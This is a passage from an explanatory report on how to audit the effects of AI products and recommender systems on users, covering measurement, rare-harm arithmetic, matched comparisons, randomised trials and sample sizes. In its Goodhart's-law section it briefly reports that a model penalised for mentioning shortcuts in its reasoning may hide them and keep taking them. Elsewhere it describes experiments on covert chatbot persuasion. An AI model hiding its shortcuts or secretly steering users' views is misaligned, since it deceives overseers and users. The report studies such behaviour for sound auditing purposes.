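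Of the 791 measures, about 57% assess the model, 43% its output, 25% the interaction between users and output, and 16% the data, with some measures falling under more than one heading. Very few cover the whole system, and most of those record energy use or emissions. Nearly half of all the measures concern fairness, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together account for about nine in ten.

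The spread across types of harm looks more even, but only from a distance:

| Type of harm | Share of measures | What the measures mostly cover |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 29% | Privacy, loss of control, users' well-being |
| Social system | 26% | Whether people can understand the system; energy and emissions |
| Allocative | 25% | Unequal shares of loans, jobs and other opportunities |
| Representational | 13% | Stereotypes and missing groups |
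| Quality of service | 7% | Worse performance for some groups |

None of the measures of social-system harm covered political, cultural or socio-economic effects, and none of the measures of interpersonal harm covered violence that technology makes easier. An auditor who wanted to know whether a feed increases political hostility, or whether an assistant helps stalkers, would have found no suitable measure among them.

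Rismani and colleagues also found no instance in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. A count of offensive sentences in a model's output, for example, is weak evidence of whether anyone read them or how readers felt. Such counts are useful warnings of a hazard, but Donabedian's condition still applies to them, and this evidence suggests that nobody had met it.

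### Behaviour, surveys and annotation

Data for measuring outcomes usually come from one of three sources. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes what users do, what users say when asked, and what raters say about the content. Recommender systems choose posts, videos or songs for each user, but the same sources are available for chatbots and many other products. AI models now do much of the rating, and their strengths and weaknesses differ enough from those of human raters to need a separate row.

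| Source | Cost | Coverage | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as clicks and time spent | Very low once the product keeps logs | Nearly all users, continuously | Habit, curiosity and page layout affect it as well as benefit |
| Surveys | Moderate, and users tire of them | A small fraction of users | Wording, careless answers, the wish to look good, differences in who replies |
| Human annotation | High, and disturbing material can harm raters | Selected items | Depends on who the raters are; they often disagree |
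| AI annotation | Low per item | Potentially every item | Can repeat one mistake across millions of items |

In practice, measures rely mostly on behavioural data, partly because there is so much of it and partly because of incentives. *Better Feeds* (2025), from KGI, an institute at Georgetown University, points out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. But a click or a long visit is ambiguous. The time someone spends on an article, a common proxy for satisfaction, can vary considerably depending on whether it was the first result they clicked.

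Surveys can get much closer to the concept, since an auditor can ask people whether a post was worth their time, as Facebook has done. The timing matters a good deal. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that chatbot developers rely on ratings of immediate satisfaction, which can diverge from long-term benefit. They cite a year-long study in which using AI made cancer specialists more productive early on but gradually eroded their expertise. A satisfaction survey in the first month would have missed the loss, and one in the twelfth might have missed it too if the specialists hadn't noticed it. An auditor therefore needs to test people's skills as well as survey them.

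The choice of annotators affects the result. For demeaning text, Wallach and colleagues suggest that linguists would be good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups would bring experience that linguists lack, and crowdworkers would probably cost least but need more training. Even experts don't always agree. When OpenAI asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether a chatbot's replies to people in distress were desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement could be due to chance, since raters who each approved half the replies at random would agree about 50% of the time.

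An AI annotator can label every conversation overnight, and its labels may be more consistent than those of tired people. Consistency makes the labels reliable but not necessarily correct. If the annotator mistakes sarcasm for despair, running it again won't help. If it comes from the same developer as the chatbot under audit, the two may also miss the same things. The usual precaution is to have people label a random sample of the same conversations and compare the results. Even a perfect annotator has only the conversations to work from, so it can't measure outcomes outside them, such as whether the user slept that night.

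### Predicting survey answers

Companies often try to combine behavioural data, which covers more users, with surveys, which are more meaningful. They survey a few thousand users, train a model to predict each answer from the user's behaviour and the content, and then use the model to estimate how everyone else would have answered. They can use these estimates both as a metric and to decide what people see. According to Stray and colleagues, this method is common in industry but rarely discussed in public.

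They add that the predictions are still proxies, which companies must keep checking against real answers. One reason is that the model learned from posts the old ranking displayed, and a new ranking will display different ones. Users' tastes also change, and so does what people post once they notice what gets attention. Ranking by the prediction also tends to favor posts the model overrates. Suppose the model overrates clickbait, which makes up 1% of all posts but 20% of the posts with the highest predicted scores. The model will look accurate in tests on posts in general, but a fifth of what people see at the top of their feeds will be clickbait.

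An old survey can't show this, so the company, or preferably the auditor, has to ask a new random sample of users about posts the new ranking has shown them. If the model predicts that 80% of those posts are worth people's time and users say 65% are, the 15-point gap is a useful finding.

Facebook's change to its News Feed in 2017 and 2018 is the best-known attempt to turn well-being into a measure. In December 2017, two of the company's researchers published a post concluding that whether social media is bad for people depends on how they use it. Scrolling passively through other people's posts may make someone feel worse, while messaging and commenting among friends can be good for them. Outside researchers had already linked passive use to envy and active use to a sense of connection.

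In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told product teams to stop focusing on "relevant content" and to aim for "more meaningful social interactions". The head of News Feed explained that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and rank those higher. To learn what counted as meaningful, the company used a panel. Zuckerberg told investors that for years it had asked thousands of people to name the most meaningful content they had seen, on Facebook or elsewhere. According to Stray's reconstruction, Facebook used past behaviour and the content of posts to predict meaningful interactions, and added the prediction to the formula that ranked the feed.

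Every link in this chain needed its own evidence. Research on active and passive use, even if sound, doesn't establish that people benefit when a feed favours posts likely to start conversations. A furious argument about immigration is an interaction, and a participant might call it meaningful. The panel's answers were arguably a more valid measure than comment counts, but the feed users saw depended on predictions.

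On the same call, Facebook told investors that it had reduced the time people spent on the service by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, in the last quarter of 2017. The drop came from updates to video recommendations and other quality changes (Stray, Partnership on AI), and the company announced the News Feed change only after the quarter had ended. The figure is decent evidence that Facebook would give up some usage, but not that users benefited, because they could have spent the saved hours on anything.

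Facebook published no results for well-being. Stray also could not find any public account of whether the panel reported more meaningful interactions after the change, though the company was well placed to check. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal published the Facebook Files, a series based on leaked internal documents. In some of these documents, company researchers warned that the new ranking rewarded outrage. *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing* cites the files as evidence that many aspects of social media still harmed users' well-being three years after the change. But that evidence doesn't compare users' well-being before and after the change, so the change's main promise remains untested in public.

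YouTube made more modest claims. For years it had pursued a billion hours of viewing a day, on the theory that people who watch for longer are happier. It learned that longer viewing didn't always mean a good experience, so from 2015 it added measures of satisfaction, and it surveyed users about particular recommendations. Its survey questions are closer than Facebook's to the concept they are meant to measure, but that concept is also narrower, since someone can be satisfied with every video and still regret spending the evening watching. A 2019 paper by YouTube's engineers also lists likes and ratings among the system's "satisfaction objectives", though many viewers never like or rate a video.

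An audit that measures an outcome too briefly can miss a later reversal. When YouTube stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, viewing in the affected group was down by half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above its earlier level.

### Counting rare harms

Some of the gravest outcomes are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false cases than real ones. Suppose 0.15% of a chatbot's users are in a suicidal crisis, and the company uses a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) to find them. The classifier flags 90% of the users who are in crisis, which is its sensitivity, and correctly leaves 99% of the others unflagged, which is its specificity. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who are in crisis and 9,985 who aren't.

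| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 1.13% of users, more than seven times the share who are in crisis, and only about 12% of those it flags are in crisis. It wrongly flags just 1% of people who aren't in crisis, but they outnumber people in crisis by more than 600 to one, so most flags are false even though it catches 90% of real cases.

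If the auditor knows both error rates, simple algebra recovers the truth. The observed rate is the true rate times the sensitivity, plus the share of users not in crisis times the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity). Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.011335 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.001335 / 0.89, which is 0.15%.

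The formula works only if specificity is known very accurately. If the auditor believes that specificity is 98.9% when it is really 99%, the estimate drops from 0.15% to 0.04%. If the auditor believes it is 99.1%, the estimate rises to 0.26%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, an auditor would need to run the classifier on roughly 40,000 people known not to be in crisis. Estimates of trends are just as unreliable. If the number of people in crisis doubled, the flagged share would rise only from 1.13% to 1.27%, and a minor software update could easily cancel out or produce a change of that size.

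It is usually cheaper to have clinicians review a random sample of the flagged cases. If they read 1,000 and confirm 12%, the auditor can multiply that 12% by the share of users flagged and divide by the sensitivity. This again gives about 0.15%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.03 percentage points. The auditor still has to estimate sensitivity, which is hard because missed cases are so rare among unflagged users, at one in every 6,600 in the table.

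This arithmetic applies to the estimates OpenAI published in October 2025. The company estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It explained in a footnote that a detector for something so rare may flag more healthy people than ill ones, and it warned that its estimates "may change materially". But it didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity of its method, or say whether it had corrected the estimates for error.

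This matters because so many people are involved. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported the 0.15% alongside ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which works out to 1.2 million people. If 0.15% was the raw share that OpenAI's software flagged, and the software had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true figure would be about 450,000. If the software raised no false alarms but missed half of all cases, the figure would be 2.4 million. These error rates are guesses, and outsiders can't narrow the range without the real ones. Any count based on conversations also leaves out people who never mention their plans to the chatbot.

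The ABC7 article also reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as helplines 9% of the time. That number appears to come from a test in which the model's replies met OpenAI's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and cautioned that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

Later publications have added more information about the chatbot's replies than about how many people are in crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a test, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, of how well models respond in realistic mental-health conversations. The test measures outputs, so a better score doesn't show whether fewer users are in danger.

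False alarms take up reviewers' time, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing material. Misses may be worse. OpenAI offers to alert parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's when a conversation suggests self-harm. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for teens* notes that the public doesn't know how often the system fails to send an alert it should. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such failures. An auditor of this feature should ask for its sensitivity first.

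### Errors that differ between groups

An error that is the same for everyone distorts the overall level but leaves comparisons between groups roughly intact. Many errors, however, differ between groups. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but Jacobs and Wallach cite research which found that men do so more often and by more. Anyone who used the profiles to estimate the height difference between men and women would get it wrong, however many profiles they collected.

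The error in a measure built from AI product data can also differ between groups. If older people read more slowly, a measure based on reading time will overstate how much they like what they see. Groups also differ in how they answer survey questions. The health-care algorithm's error affected Black patients in particular.

The problem is worse when the harm is rare. Suppose that teenagers and adults are equally likely to be in crisis, at 0.15%, but teenagers joke about dying more often, so the classifier's specificity is 98% for them and 99% for adults. It will flag 2.13% of teenagers and 1.13% of adults, and an auditor who took those rates at face value would wrongly report that teenagers are in crisis at nearly twice the adult rate. A classifier that works poorly in Tagalog might instead miss most crises among people who write in it, making those users look unusually healthy.

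Auditors should therefore estimate error rates separately for each group they intend to compare. This is expensive for small groups, and a company may not hold the necessary data on age, ethnicity or language. Where that data is missing, reporting no comparison is safer than assuming that the error rates are equal.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure also tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the standard example, school test scores are a fair guide to what pupils know until schools use them for important decisions and teachers start to teach to the test.

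Suppose a chatbot company uses a classifier to flag conversations for emotional dependence. The share of conversations flagged is a rough guide to how many users are dependent, because dependent users tend to write certain things. The company then tells a product team to halve that share. The team could help people rebuild their friendships, which is slow, or it could narrow the definition of dependence, or train the chatbot to change the subject whenever someone mentions being attached to it. All three would lower the share, but only the first would make anyone less dependent.

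A measure can become misleading without anyone cheating. YouTube's engineers looked for changes that raised viewing time by as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found around 150 small gains. If each raised viewing time by 0.2%, together they would raise it by about 35%. A team that keeps every change that increases viewing time will also keep those that do so for bad reasons, such as by making thumbnails more tempting, and their effects add up too. Automated training also keeps whatever improves the measure, but much faster. For example, if developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it may stop mentioning them and still take them.

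An auditor can watch for this by keeping a second measure that is harder to influence, such as a yearly questionnaire given to a new random sample of users, with some questions the company hasn't seen. The two measures will never match exactly, but the gap between them should stay roughly constant. If flagged conversations fall by 40% but the questionnaire finds as many dependent users as before, the auditor should stop relying on the flags.

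## Showing that the AI system caused the outcome

In a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, warn against attributing either change to the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the change of season might explain both changes.

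To show that a system caused an outcome, an auditor needs a baseline, ideally what would have happened to the same people without the system or with a different version of it. Nobody can observe this, because the same person can't both use and avoid a chatbot in the same month. Auditors have to find a substitute, and how reliable their findings are depends largely on how good the substitute is.

Comparing users with their own past is the easiest substitute for a comparison group, but usually a poor one. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), researchers asked 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, about their sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life, and asked again four weeks later. The study had no comparison group of similar people who didn't use Ash. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many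 would have felt better a month later anyway. If loneliness falls from 50 points to 45 among new users of a chatbot, and from 50 to 46 among similar people who don't use one, at most one of the five points is due to the chatbot.

The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group does, as it did with Tessa. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on companion chatbots, talking to one relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, though the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial that compared Replika, a popular companion chatbot,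 with word games. The right comparison is whatever users would otherwise have done, which an auditor can at least ask them about.

### Test accounts

An auditor can set up test accounts to pose as users. The auditor can then run the same kind of paired test on a video app as on a hiring tool, for instance by giving two accounts the same viewing history but different ages. Many systems vary their output at random, so the auditor needs enough pairs to rule out chance.

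The equivalent for a chatbot is to send the same prompts repeatedly and watch for changes in the answers. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recommend this for catching a company that secretly instructs its chatbot to take political sides. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of detecting such an instruction because its effects have to show up in the chatbot's answers.

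Test accounts are good evidence about a system's outputs, but they can't show how those outputs affect people, such as whether users become lonelier or better informed. Auditors also have to guess how real users behave when they design the accounts. An account that clicks on every recommendation may end up watching extremist videos, which shows that recommendations can lead there but not how many people follow them.

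### Panels and donated data

Real users can fill part of this gap by donating their data. They might download their history from a platform and pass it to researchers, or install a browser extension that records what they see. A panel is a group of people who do this over time and usually answer surveys as well. Such data can correct mistaken ideas about how people use a system. For example, research found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, after many commentators had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recount in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

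Milli's team used donated data to audit Twitter in February 2023, before it became X. They recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline. Twitter ranked that timeline by predicting how people would engage with each tweet, for instance by replying or lingering on it. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed together in random order.

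The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much a quantity typically varies. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of cases lie within one SD of the average. Compared with the latest tweets, the personalised ones expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). They also made readers feel worse about those opponents (0.17 SD). Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked.

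Since each participant rated both timelines, differences between people can't explain the results. The results are strong evidence of what the algorithm selected and of how people reacted to single tweets in a survey. They don't show that reading the personalised timeline for months makes anyone more hostile, because nobody in the study spent months with only one of the timelines.

Panels can follow people for longer, but participants then choose how much they use the product. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues controlled for each person's initial loneliness, but a break-up in the second week could have made someone both lonelier and inclined to talk to ChatGPT more. The extra time with ChatGPT might have been a result of the loneliness, a cause of it or both.

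### Amplification needs a stated baseline

Critics often accuse platforms of amplifying harmful posts, which means showing them more often than they would otherwise appear. Measuring amplification therefore requires a baseline, and most platforms have no neutral version to use as one.

Suppose 8% of the posts in a user's feed attack the opposing party. Such posts make up 5% of the latest posts from accounts she follows, 2% of all public posts on the platform and 10% of what last year's algorithm would have shown her. It is then correct to say that the feed amplifies these posts by a factor of 1.6 compared with a chronological feed, that it amplifies them by a factor of 4 compared with the whole platform, and that it reduces them by a fifth compared with last year's algorithm.

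Milli and colleagues had good reasons to use a chronological baseline. Twitter offered it as an option, and it reflects users' choices about whom to follow. But a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. It may also contain past effects of the algorithm, if users found some accounts through its recommendations or writers learned which posts it promotes. Even a feed built entirely from accounts a user chose may not match her wishes, since a person who follows a newspaper for its science coverage may not want its angriest political columns.

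To measure those wishes, the researchers built a third timeline from the tweets that participants said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement-based one, but possibly more posts that agreed with what readers already believed. Even a chronological timeline isn't an option on an app that chooses videos from accounts the user doesn't follow, because a stream of every upload would be unwatchable.

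An audit criterion about amplification should specify its baseline, as in "the feed shows no more hostile posts than the user's chronological feed". If the platform has no chronological feed, its previous algorithm may be the most useful baseline, because the company could go back to it.

### Comparison with a matched population

When an auditor can't choose who uses a system, the next best option is often to compare its results with those of a similar population that doesn't use it. Driverless cars are a good test of this method because the outcome is physical and there is a long record of human driving.

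Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the areas where it operates. The rate was 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, or roughly 180 crashes against an expected 1,020. The count includes injury crashes regardless of fault, and anyone can repeat the calculation from public data.

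Waymo builds the human crash rate from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because it counts its own cars that way. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting crashes would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are. Next, it gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes. Finally, it raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police.

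These steps affect the result, but not enough to overturn it. Without the allowance for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such allowance for crashes that set off an airbag, and still finds an 82% reduction. The weighting by location may matter more. The San Francisco area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes the company estimates human drivers would have had. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be about 73%.

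The comparison leaves some differences uncorrected. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't match the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026), reporting an earlier release of the data, described a comparison with drivers "traveling identical routes during the same timeframe", but the method is less precise than that. To cancel out the difference, the human crash rate in matched conditions would have to be less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate, and it is hard to think of an omitted factor that large. The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on these streets is therefore strong, though the exact percentage is uncertain.

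The right comparison depends on what the auditor wants to know. The human drivers here include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, which is fair if the question is how Waymo compares with how people drive now. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a taxi would want a comparison with professional drivers, and Waymo says no suitable public data exist for them. Waymo's use of newer cars seems to explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, injury claims were 92% lower for Waymo than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent human-driven models.

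The comparison also doesn't cover freeways, and Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. It counts only crashes in which something touches the Waymo, to match how police data count crashes of human-driven vehicles. It therefore misses a crash in which a driver swerves around a stalled Waymo and hits a cyclist. It also doesn't account for any effect Waymo has on the number of trips, even though a ride that replaces a walk adds some risk of a crash.

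Matching works much less well for chatbots and feeds. Waymo's effect is large enough to detect despite moderate errors in the comparison, while a chatbot's effect on loneliness seems to be a small fraction of a standard deviation. People who choose to use a companion chatbot could easily differ from non-users by more than that before they start, in ways that no questionnaire measures.

### Randomised experiments

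Randomisation deals with this problem. If chance alone decides who uses a system, the users and the comparison group will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured. A technology company can do this by launching a feature for everyone except a randomly chosen "held-out" group. Companies routinely run similar tests to see which version of a feed keeps people coming back, and they could measure well-being in the same way.

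Outsiders have run experiments without a platform's help. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), by researchers who have done this, explains how a browser extension can capture a feed, reorder the posts and show the user the result without changing the platform's algorithm.

The largest experiment of this kind ran for six months on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US presidential election. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative algorithms. For example, one algorithm promoted compassionate and thoughtful posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added stories from credible news organisations.

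On average, the alternative feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points. Similar gaps in the United States have grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. Participants spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

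The researchers named ten main outcomes in advance, and three showed statistically significant effects. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time, if the tests were independent. Three is more than chance would normally produce, but the result for hostility only just met the threshold and would be worth repeating. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, including one that restored a chronological feed, found no effect on polarisation. A ten-day experiment on X found that polarisation fell by 2.1 points.

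An experiment shows the effect only of what the researchers assigned at random. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to different kinds of conversation, but did not randomise how much they chatted. After adjusting for time spent chatting, they found that voice users were slightly less lonely than text users. But voice itself made people chat for longer (about six minutes a day with the more expressive voice, and just over four with text), and adjusting for something the treatment changed can bring back the bias that randomisation is meant to remove.

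Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's personality instead. They adjusted a model's internal workings to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The warmer versions increased people's sadness at parting from the chatbot by 6 points on a 100-point scale but had no discernible effect on their emotional or social health. For emotional health, the estimate was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. The narrow interval makes this result much more informative than a null result from a small trial.

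Kirk's team also assigned some participants to discuss emotional matters and others to discuss politics. After a month, the emotional group had slightly worse emotional health than the political group, by 0.06 SD. This looks more like a missed benefit than harm, because the emotional group was no worse off than people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the political group was better off. But the comparison with single-conversation users is weaker, because the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to a month of use or a single conversation.

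Neither trial included people who gave up chatbots altogether. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provided that comparison in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by paying 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Compared with the shorter break, the longer one reduced loneliness by about 0.10 SD and increased the time people spent with others in person. The difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and errands, and some said they had asked other people for help instead during the break.

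This is some of the best evidence so far on ordinary use of assistants, but it is fragile. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial planned to detect an effect of at least 0.30 SD, three times the effect observed. When a trial is small for the effect it studies, chance tends to exaggerate the results that reach significance. The researchers also departed from their registered plan for the main analysis, although the original approach gave similar estimates. Participants knew they were giving up AI, which may have prompted them to make other plans. The trial included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, who may depend on AI less than others do.

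### From the laboratory to ordinary use

A randomised experiment can still mislead if it creates a situation that is rare in ordinary use. Many experiments have shown that chatbots can change people's political views, but nearly all paid people to discuss an assigned topic with a chatbot told to persuade them. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose the topics.

The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used an ordinary version, while others used one that argued against their views on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. At the end, some of those with the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

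The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted views by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income, the shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point shift has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise the subject. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants in the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. The 0.034 figure is an average over the whole group, including those participants. To estimate the effect on people who received the arguments, the researchers divided it by 0.51, the amount by which the covert version had raised the share of people receiving them. The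 result, about 0.07 SD, is still far below 0.36, so a passing remark also seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

Both numbers would be useful in an audit. The test of open persuasion measures what the system can do when used that way, while the average over all users is closer to its effect on the public. An auditor who reported only the open-persuasion result would greatly overstate the effect of a covert campaign. The smaller effect could still matter in a close election, and it comes from a deliberately restrained attempt on a single issue.

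### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require large experiments. Researchers conventionally plan for a 5% risk of reporting an effect when there is none and an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real effect of a given size. For two groups of equal size and an effect of *d* standard deviations, the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

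The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the effect is squared, halving it quadruples the number of people needed.

| Effect (SD) | People per group | A finding of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 120 | One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) |
| 0.10 | 1,600 | Less loneliness after two weeks without AI (Zhao and colleagues) |
| 0.034 | 13,600 | Eight weeks of covert persuasion (Velez and colleagues) |
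| 0.027 | 21,500 | Less political hostility with alternative feeds (Stray and colleagues) |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | |

The studies in the table needed fewer people partly because they measured the same participants before and after. If answers at the start and end have a correlation of *r*, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the number of participants needed by 1 − *r*². For a stable attitude with a correlation of 0.9, the 39,000 falls to about 7,500. For a mood that changes from week to week, the reduction is much smaller. If a fifth of participants drop out, an experiment has to recruit a quarter more to make up for them.

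At the rates Zhao's team paid, an experiment with 39,000 people in each group would cost about $5 million in payments to participants alone. Few outside auditors could afford that. A company with a billion users could hold out 0.1% of them, a million people, as a control group and measure the effect as part of its normal testing. Small effects on very large groups are therefore detectable mainly by the company that causes them.

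Small effects can still do a lot of harm. Suppose 5% of a billion users are severely lonely, and a change to a chatbot makes everyone lonelier by 0.02 standard deviations. If loneliness follows a bell curve, the share who are severely lonely rises to about 5.2%, or roughly two million more people.

Rare harms and small subgroups need even larger experiments. If 0.15% of users are in a suicidal crisis in a given week, detecting a rise to 0.18% would take nearly 290,000 people in each group, even with a perfect measure of who is in crisis. If teenagers make up 5% of an experiment with 1,600 people per group, each group has only 80 teenagers. The auditor could reliably detect only effects of about 0.44 SD or more on teenagers, which is larger than any effect in the table. An auditor who finds no significant harm in such a small subgroup should report the confidence interval, so readers can see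 how much harm the experiment could have missed.

### Slow effects and spillover

Some effects take longer to appear than most experiments last. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) gave 992 people personalised or ordinary chatbots for five days. That was long enough to find differences in how people sought advice and shared information, but too short for a friendship to lapse. In Kirk's trial, people initially found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. A one-day test would have overestimated the appeal of warmth and shown nothing about attachment.

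Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking algorithm, so their six-month experiment probably measured the effect after users had adjusted. But long experiments lose participants. The team received 16,823 responses to its first survey and 3,739 to its last. They found no sign that dropout differed between the groups, which supports the comparison, though people who stay for six months may not be typical users. For effects that take years, such as those on a child's education, an auditor may have to rely on a company introducing a product in some randomly chosen places before others.

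Experiments on individuals also miss spillover, which happens when the system affects people through other people. Suppose an AI tool helps applicants write better letters, and a hundred people with the tool compete with a hundred people without it for twenty jobs. If the first group gets fifteen of the jobs, the tool will appear to triple an applicant's chances. But there are still only twenty jobs, so the benefit might vanish if everyone had the tool.

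Spillover can also hide an effect. In the feed experiment, participants with calmer feeds still read posts by people who were writing for the old algorithm. Stray and colleagues expect hostility to fall more if a platform changed the feed for everyone, because writers would adapt to what the new ranking rewarded. That is plausible, but an experiment run through a browser extension can't test it.

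One remedy is to randomise whole towns or schools, so that most of the people who influence one another are in the same group. This takes many more participants, because people in the same town or school tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. With 100 pupils per school and a correlation of 0.05 between pupils in the same school, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about six. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would then take about 9,300 pupils per group instead of 1,600.

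### The ethics of experimenting on users

An experiment that could reveal harm may also harm its participants. Kirk's team obtained informed consent and ethics board approval, and monitored participants' welfare throughout. Velez's participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which may have made them more wary and the covert arguments less effective. Consent often has this drawback, but it is usually worth obtaining when a study involves people's politics or mental health.

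Companies seldom ask for comparable consent before they test a new feed. A company that changes its chatbot for everyone at once also exposes people to an unknown effect, and it has no comparison group with which to measure that effect. Holding out a group would provide the comparison without making the change any riskier for the people who receive it. This weakens the case against careful experiments, at least when the company was going to make the change anyway.

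Some experiments would still be unethical. For example, an auditor who suspects that a chatbot encourages eating disorders can't assign teenagers to use it. The auditor can sometimes randomly offer current users a break or a stronger safeguard instead, as Zhao's team did with AI assistants in general. Withholding a safeguard also raises an ethical problem if there is already good evidence that it works. If a company can't introduce the safeguard everywhere at once, introducing it in a random order creates a comparison group without making anyone wait longer than necessary. The auditor should also decide in advance what level of harm would stop the experiment, and someone outside the company should check for it during the experiment.

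## Taking criteria from industry practice or from general principles

Even if an experiment shows that a chatbot makes people lonelier, an auditor can mark it down for that only if the audit's criteria cover loneliness. The two usual ways to write criteria are to start with a general principle, such as fairness, and derive something testable from it, or to start with the tests and reviews that companies already run, pick out the good ones and expect every company to adopt them.

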